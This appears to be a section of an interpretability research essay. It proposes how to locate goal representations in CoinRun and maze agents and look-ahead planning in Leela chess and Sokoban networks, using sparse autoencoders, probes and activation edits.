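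If a feature's strength identifies the target, the researcher has to compare activation strengths, because a list of which features are active would not reveal the target.

Linear probes on the same agent identified the current target best in conv3a, with 99.3% accuracy, and the direction of movement best in the second fully connected layer, with 67.3%. Together with the maze results, this suggests looking for targets in the middle or later convolutional layers and for actions in the layers after them. Both studies measured behaviour, so they can't show whether the same activity also changes the critic's output.

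### A protocol for separating possible goals

No known study has combined these steps in one experiment. For CoinRun, the first step is to build levels in which the coin, the wall and the right edge are in different places. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as useless for this purpose if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. The original CoinRun levels are close to this case, because running to the end also collects the coin.

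Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a level and can walk through the wall. Two levels are enough to give each of the three possible goals a different pattern of first moves:

| What the agent pursues | Coin on the left, wall on the right | Wall on the left, coin on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Left | Right |
| Wall | Right | Left |
| Right edge | Right | Right |

The agent may never have needed to walk left in training, so the researcher should first check that it can. Extending the level beyond the wall also moves the right edge without moving the coin or the wall. An agent that prefers moving right should then behave like one that tries to reach the edge, but the agent that prefers moving right doesn't need a feature for the edge's position.

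Many versions of one layout are better than a few unrelated levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each of their maze agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting square but different cheese positions. Running an agent with a dictionary attached on such a set would also show which features track the cheese's position.

The second step is to sort the features in a torso dictionary. The researcher moves one object at a time, keeps the agent in place and records the average change in each feature's activation. If a feature changes by 0.8 when the wall moves and by only 0.1 when the coin, the edge or an unrelated crate moves, it follows the wall. In a layer with a spatial grid, the peak of the activation should also move with the object. For example, the maze agent's 16×16 grid covers 25×25 squares, so moving the cheese by five squares should move the peak by about three cells.

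The third step is to alter the features at each site. The researcher replaces a feature's activation with its value from a level where the feature's object is elsewhere, leaves the rest of the site's activation unchanged, and records the effects on the policy and value outputs. Controls should include random features changed by the same amount. The maze agent has 15 action outputs for only five moves, so the researcher has to add the probabilities of outputs that produce the same move before measuring the effect on the policy. The researcher also has to run whole episodes, because a small change in probabilities at one square may not change where the agent ends up.

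After the torso edits, edits inside the value head can show whether the critic still uses the wall there, and edits inside a policy head with hidden layers can do the same for the actor. For a torso feature, these are the main possible results:

| What the feature follows | Change in action | Change in value | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Towards the new location | Yes | Actor and critic both use the coin's location |
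| Wall | Little or none | Yes | Proxy goal of the critic only |
| Right edge | Towards the new location | Little or none | Proxy goal of the actor only |
| Any of the three | Little or none | Little or none | Unused information, or other features carry the same information |
| None of them | The same move in every level | Either | Action feature |

If neither output changes, the researcher should edit all the features that follow the same object together. The maze agent had at least 11 channels that tracked the cheese, so changing only one may have little effect. If no torso feature follows any object, the next checks are a linear probe and the test for a constant preference.

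A feature that follows the coin and redirects the agent could still represent only a location that later layers use, rather than a goal. To tell these apart, it helps to compare two agents with the same architecture and similar skill, one that pursues the proxy and one that pursues the coin. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced pursuit of the proxy in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels.

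The share of training levels that must separate the two goals varies between games. With ordinary training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10% in a maze where the cheese is usually in a corner, but only 1% in one where it is usually on a dish. In the corner maze, 1% was also enough when the training method favoured levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. The researcher should therefore confirm each agent's goal from its behaviour before comparing the agents' dictionaries.

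The agent that pursues the coin also serves as a check on the protocol, which should find a coin feature that affects this agent's policy. If the other agent has a similar coin feature that doesn't affect its policy, the difference in goals would lie in the weights of the layers after the feature. A transcoder fitted to those layers would then be more useful than another SAE on the torso.

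## Choosing a site to find planning

An AlphaZero-style program can plan in its tree search, which runs the network hundreds of times, or within a single forward pass. The search stores its tree and visit counts in ordinary computer memory, not in the network's activations, so a sparse autoencoder trained on those activations cannot capture them. The network evaluates each simulated position in a separate pass, and the features active in that pass describe only that position, not the lines the search rejected elsewhere in the tree.

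Planning inside the network means look-ahead, in which the network represents later moves and uses them to choose the present one within a single forward pass. Training could produce look-ahead, because the policy learns from visit counts that depend on later moves. But the network could also learn to recognise positions where the search favours a certain move, without representing what happens afterwards. Strong play without search is therefore only weak evidence of look-ahead.

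### What counts as evidence

A researcher needs to find activity that represents a later move, and to show that altering it changes the present choice.

To test for planning, the researcher has to alter the representation of a later move, leave that of the present move alone, and check whether the present choice changes to suit the altered later move. Finding a representation of later moves isn't enough. The corridor agent always moves right on squares 2 and 3, so a probe that detects square 2 can predict the next two moves even if the agent just follows a fixed rule for each square. As with goals, an intervention alone isn't enough, because it could just strengthen an action feature.

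Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) use a similar standard in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They say a network causally represents its plan if a simple model can predict those actions from the activations, and if changing the activations changes the actions to match. They reserve "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best, so a network can look ahead along a single sequence of actions without searching.

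### Later moves in Leela's torso

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for both kinds of evidence in a Leela network with its search switched off. This network is older than BT4 and has 15 layers, with 768 numbers per square. From 900,000 Lichess chess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a much smaller network doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn separately.

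They made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. Then they ran the original position, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the changed position. In layer 10, doing this on the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct first move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, which is enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each position, excluding the changed square and the first move's target, had an average effect of only 0.55.

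In layer 12, one attention head often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting the single attention weight between these squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In later layers, the first move's target square matters most.

Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads that follow the moves of a particular piece, including 29 for rooks. When the third move was by a rook, knight or bishop, they stopped that piece's heads from carrying information away from the move's target square. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles that continue beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute some consequences of the third move as well as the move itself.

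To test whether the activations identify the third move, they trained a probe that scores each square $y$ as a possible target:

$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y) \cdot (V h_{t_1})$$

Here $h_y$ is the activation on square $y$, $h_{t_1}$ is the activation on the first move's target square, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. After layer 12, the highest-scoring square was correct in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

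The probe needs the activations on two squares. A per-square SAE takes only one square's activations as input, so it might learn a feature for "a rook can usefully land here" without indicating which first move makes this possible. Dictionaries for attention modules, like the ones Lin and colleagues used to trace moves in BT4, are better suited to describing that link.

The policy and value heads both use this computation. Jenner and colleagues' interventions had similar effects on the predicted probability of a win and on the move's probability. One attention head in the last layer was important for the value but didn't stand out for the policy, so a dictionary that omits the last layer could miss part of what the critic uses.

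The puzzles favour look-ahead by design. In 83% of them, the first two moves end on the same square, often because the player sacrifices a piece. In the other puzzles, most effects were weaker, and removing the single attention weight in layer 12 mattered less than removing that head's other 4,095 weights. The study also followed only the correct line, so it provides no evidence of search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extends the work and reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, but that this varies greatly between positions. A feature for later moves could therefore be inactive in most ordinary games, so the training data for a dictionary should include many difficult positions.

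### Solutions that the last layer overrides

The same network sometimes computes the right move and then outputs a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek passed each layer's activations to the policy head, leaving out what the later layers would have added, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles that an intermediate layer solves but the final output doesn't, and called them forgotten puzzles.

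Look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles. Replacing the activations on the third move's target square had a similar but weaker pattern of effects, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the final output usually replaces the solution with a quiet move, even though most of the solutions are checks or captures. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still has the highest probability after the last attention module, so in those puzzles only the last MLP can have caused the change.

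Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network has learned a preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they shifted the layer 13 activations in a direction that makes the policy put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and random directions had much smaller effects in a test on general puzzles. The pawn feature that lowered the probability of a mate in BT4 could be another example of this preference.

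However, in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edit also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than uncover solutions the network had already computed. It fixed 519 puzzles in total and broke 129 that the network had previously solved. A general push towards aggressive moves should help in puzzles whether or not the network has already computed the solution, because the solution is often a sacrifice.

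A dictionary fitted after the last layer might therefore contain a feature for the quiet move but none for the mate. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network had failed to look ahead. Fitting the dictionary after layer 13 or after the last attention module avoids this in many positions, and a transcoder for the last MLP could show which features cause the override. The last layer still improves play overall. In a tournament between the layers, the full network had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 2268, while the policy from layer 13 had 1670.

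In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move. This doesn't show that the value head represents the winning line when the network is choosing its first move, because the two ratings come from separate forward passes on later positions, where the network has one move fewer to look ahead.

### Sokoban agents and internal time steps

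The clearest evidence of a longer plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies have no tree search, so any planning has to happen inside the network.

The DRC(3,3) architecture has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each. The layers run three times before every action, in steps called ticks, and the network carries its memory over to the next action. The hidden state alone has nine versions per action, so choosing a site means choosing both a layer and a tick. After the last tick, a single MLP with 256 hidden units processes the final layer's output for both the policy and the value, so the agent has no separate hidden layers for a policy-head and a value-head dictionary.

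In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. They trained one linear probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Another predicted how the agent would next step onto the square. Both probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square, and both did much better than probes on the raw observation.

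When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, the probes' predictions became more accurate. The predicted pushes formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the agent dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one. The evidence that it evaluates plans consists mainly of such examples.

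They then tried to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They added the probe's "never" direction on squares along the short route, and the direction of the long route at its start. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes. These are the shares of levels that the agent solved by the long route:

| Layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
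|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes were about equally accurate in all three layers, but editing the box's route worked best in layer 3. The random results varied widely between runs. The edit at the start of the long route may directly set the next action, so these success rates don't isolate the effect of later moves.

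Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study used difficult standard levels instead of specially designed ones. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4, and using it to edit the activations changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The probe for agent directions had an F1 score of 72.3, but its edits worked in only 7.1% of cases. The probes therefore differ far more in causal effect than in accuracy.

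### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read the plan from individual channels without a probe. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which represent future movements of boxes or of the agent. Some represent movements within about 10 steps, while others represent much later movements.

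To check that these channels store the plan, they erased the channels' memory of earlier steps but let the network recompute their activations from the current observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels, by 41.3% for a random 37 of them, and by 10.5% for the 37 other channels. They also edited the activations to make the agent take a different action:

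| What the researchers edited | What it represents | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | Future box movements | 86.3% |
| Box-direction probe | Future box movements | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | Future agent movements | 53.2% |
| Agent-direction probe | Future agent movements | 20.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | The next action only | 98.9% |
| Next-action channels, whole board | The next action only | 99.7% |

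The probe figures are higher than in the earlier comparison because here an edit counts as successful if it works for any suitable alternative direction. The next-action channels have the largest effect on the action, but they contain no plan. A researcher who ranked sites only by this effect would choose one next to the output and miss the later moves.

Because the channels show the plan directly, Taufeeque and colleagues could work out how the network builds it. The first weights activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Other weights then extend each path by a square or so at a time, in both directions. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and remove it. On each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 helped the agent solve a 40×40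 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

In one level where a box has two equally good routes, both are visible in the activations at an early tick, but four ticks later only one direction remains active on the box's square. Later activations show only the chosen route. A dictionary meant to show how the agent chooses between plans should therefore be trained on data that includes the earliest ticks of each level.

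The network uses the same weights at every tick, so it makes sense to fit one dictionary per layer to all the ticks and follow each feature's activation over time. Separate dictionaries for each tick might divide the same information into different features, which would make it hard to follow a plan as it develops. A splice test also has to run for several actions, because a reconstruction error at one tick enters the memory and can affect later ticks.

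An SAE may add little for channels that people can already interpret. It could be more useful for the 29 path channels that combine several directions and the 21 other channels that Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label. No known study has fitted an SAE to this agent.

The critic's role in this planning is less certain. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues searched for a separate value estimate for each competing plan and found none. In 2025, they suggested that the value output probably depends on how many squares are active in the path channels. This is plausible because every step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer remaining path should lower the expected return. Researchers could test this by adding a step to the represented path and checking whether the value falls by about 0.1. If it does, the path features affect the value as well as the policy.

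### A dictionary for pairs of positions

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, argues that methods applied to a single hidden state can't interpret reasoning over several steps. His alternative builds on Schut and colleagues' comparison of better and worse lines from the search. He used the torso of an older, convolutional Leela network, and ran it on the current position $s_0$ and on positions reached after $t$ moves of a better line ($s_t^+$) and a worse one ($s_t^-$). The SAE's two inputs join these activations:

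$$h^+ = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^+)], \qquad h^- = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^-)]$$

The dictionary has two groups of features. The shared features $c$ should represent what both inputs have in common, mainly the current position, and the differentiating features $d$ should represent what distinguishes the lines. In addition to the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms, the loss contains

$$\mathcal{L}_{contrast} = \|c^+ - c^-\|_1 + \|d^+ \odot d^-\|_1$$

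where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose a shared feature has an activation of 0.8 for the better line and 0.5 for the worse one, and a differentiating feature has 0.6 and 0.2. The loss is then $0.3 + 0.12 = 0.42$. It falls to zero if the shared feature is equally active for both lines and the differentiating feature is active for only one. Two more terms train the shared features to reconstruct the current position and the differentiating features to predict which line is better.

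Poupart found features that seem to represent the protection of pieces and threats by rooks, but he selected these examples by hand. As a check, he trained linear probes to tell better lines from worse ones:

| Features used by the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| Differentiating | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| All | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

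If the two kinds of line are equally common, guessing at random gives about 0.5 on all three measures. The features therefore barely distinguish the lines, although the training loss rewarded the differentiating features for distinguishing them. Poupart writes that the probe does better with the shared features, but his results in the table show the opposite. The SAE seems to have processed single squares, many of which look the same in both lines, and this may explain part of the low score.

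Even with better training, a feature active on the later position wouldn't show that the network anticipated that position when it ran on $s_0$, because the network receives the later position as an input. The method can help explain how the network evaluates positions in the external search. To look for internal look-ahead, a researcher would have to use only the activations from $s_0$ and test whether their features predict the later moves.

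### Whether one state can show a plan

The Sokoban results show that a single state can contain a plan. At one tick, the path channels can represent the future movements of several boxes across the whole board. A per-square dictionary fitted to that state could learn a feature for "a box will move right from here", and the dictionary's activations across the board would trace a route. No single feature would represent the whole plan, so the researcher would need to examine the features on all squares together.

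A single state is less informative about how the network arrived at the plan, which requires activations from several ticks or, in a network without ticks, from several layers. In Leela, information about the third move matters most on that move's target square around layer 10, and attention then moves it to the first move's target square. A dictionary for one layer could contain either stage, but showing that one leads to the other requires comparing layers or using a dictionary for the attention modules.

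### Which site to try first

The evidence favours the middle of the torso, and in Leela particularly layers 10 to 12 (numbered from 0 to 14). Interventions there show that information stored at the square of a later move affects the network's choice of current move. The late torso is better for studying how the network settles on a move or overrides a solution, but the solution itself may no longer determine the output there.

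Leela's policy head is a poor place to look for later moves. Its hidden layers process each square separately, and it scores each move using only the move's start and end squares. A later rook mate on h4 can therefore affect the score of a knight move to g6 only if the torso has already transferred information about the mate to one of the knight move's two squares. A policy head with connections between distant squares could behave differently.

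The value head can combine information from the whole board, but it first reduces each square's 768 numbers to 32. It might keep only the fact that the position is winning and discard the moves that make it winning. Edits in the value head can test only whether the critic's estimate depends on a later move.

A direct comparison would need one agent with hidden layers in both its policy and value heads, and dictionaries fitted at several torso depths and in both heads. The researcher would collect pairs of positions in which the present move works only if a later one does. For the knight and rook puzzle, the paired position could have a piece that blocks the rook's path to h4 but doesn't affect g6. At each site, the researcher would look for features on h4 that are active only when the mate is possible, copy their activations from the blocked position into the original, and record how the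 knight move's probability and the predicted probability of a win change. Random features on h4 would serve as a control.

The effect of replacing the whole activation on h4 is a baseline for judging the effect of replacing individual features. If replacing the whole activation lowers the move's log odds by 1.88 and replacing a few features lowers them by 1.5, those features account for about 80% of the effect. If the SAE's features reproduce only 10% of the effect, a probe can show whether the SAE missed the information about the mate. If replacing the whole activation has no effect, that information has already moved to another square or the network doesn't use it.

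The puzzles that the last layer gets wrong would also show whether the actor and critic heads use look-ahead differently. If copying the blocked rook's features lowers the predicted probability of a win but hardly changes the chosen move, the critic is using a later move that the actor's output no longer reflects.
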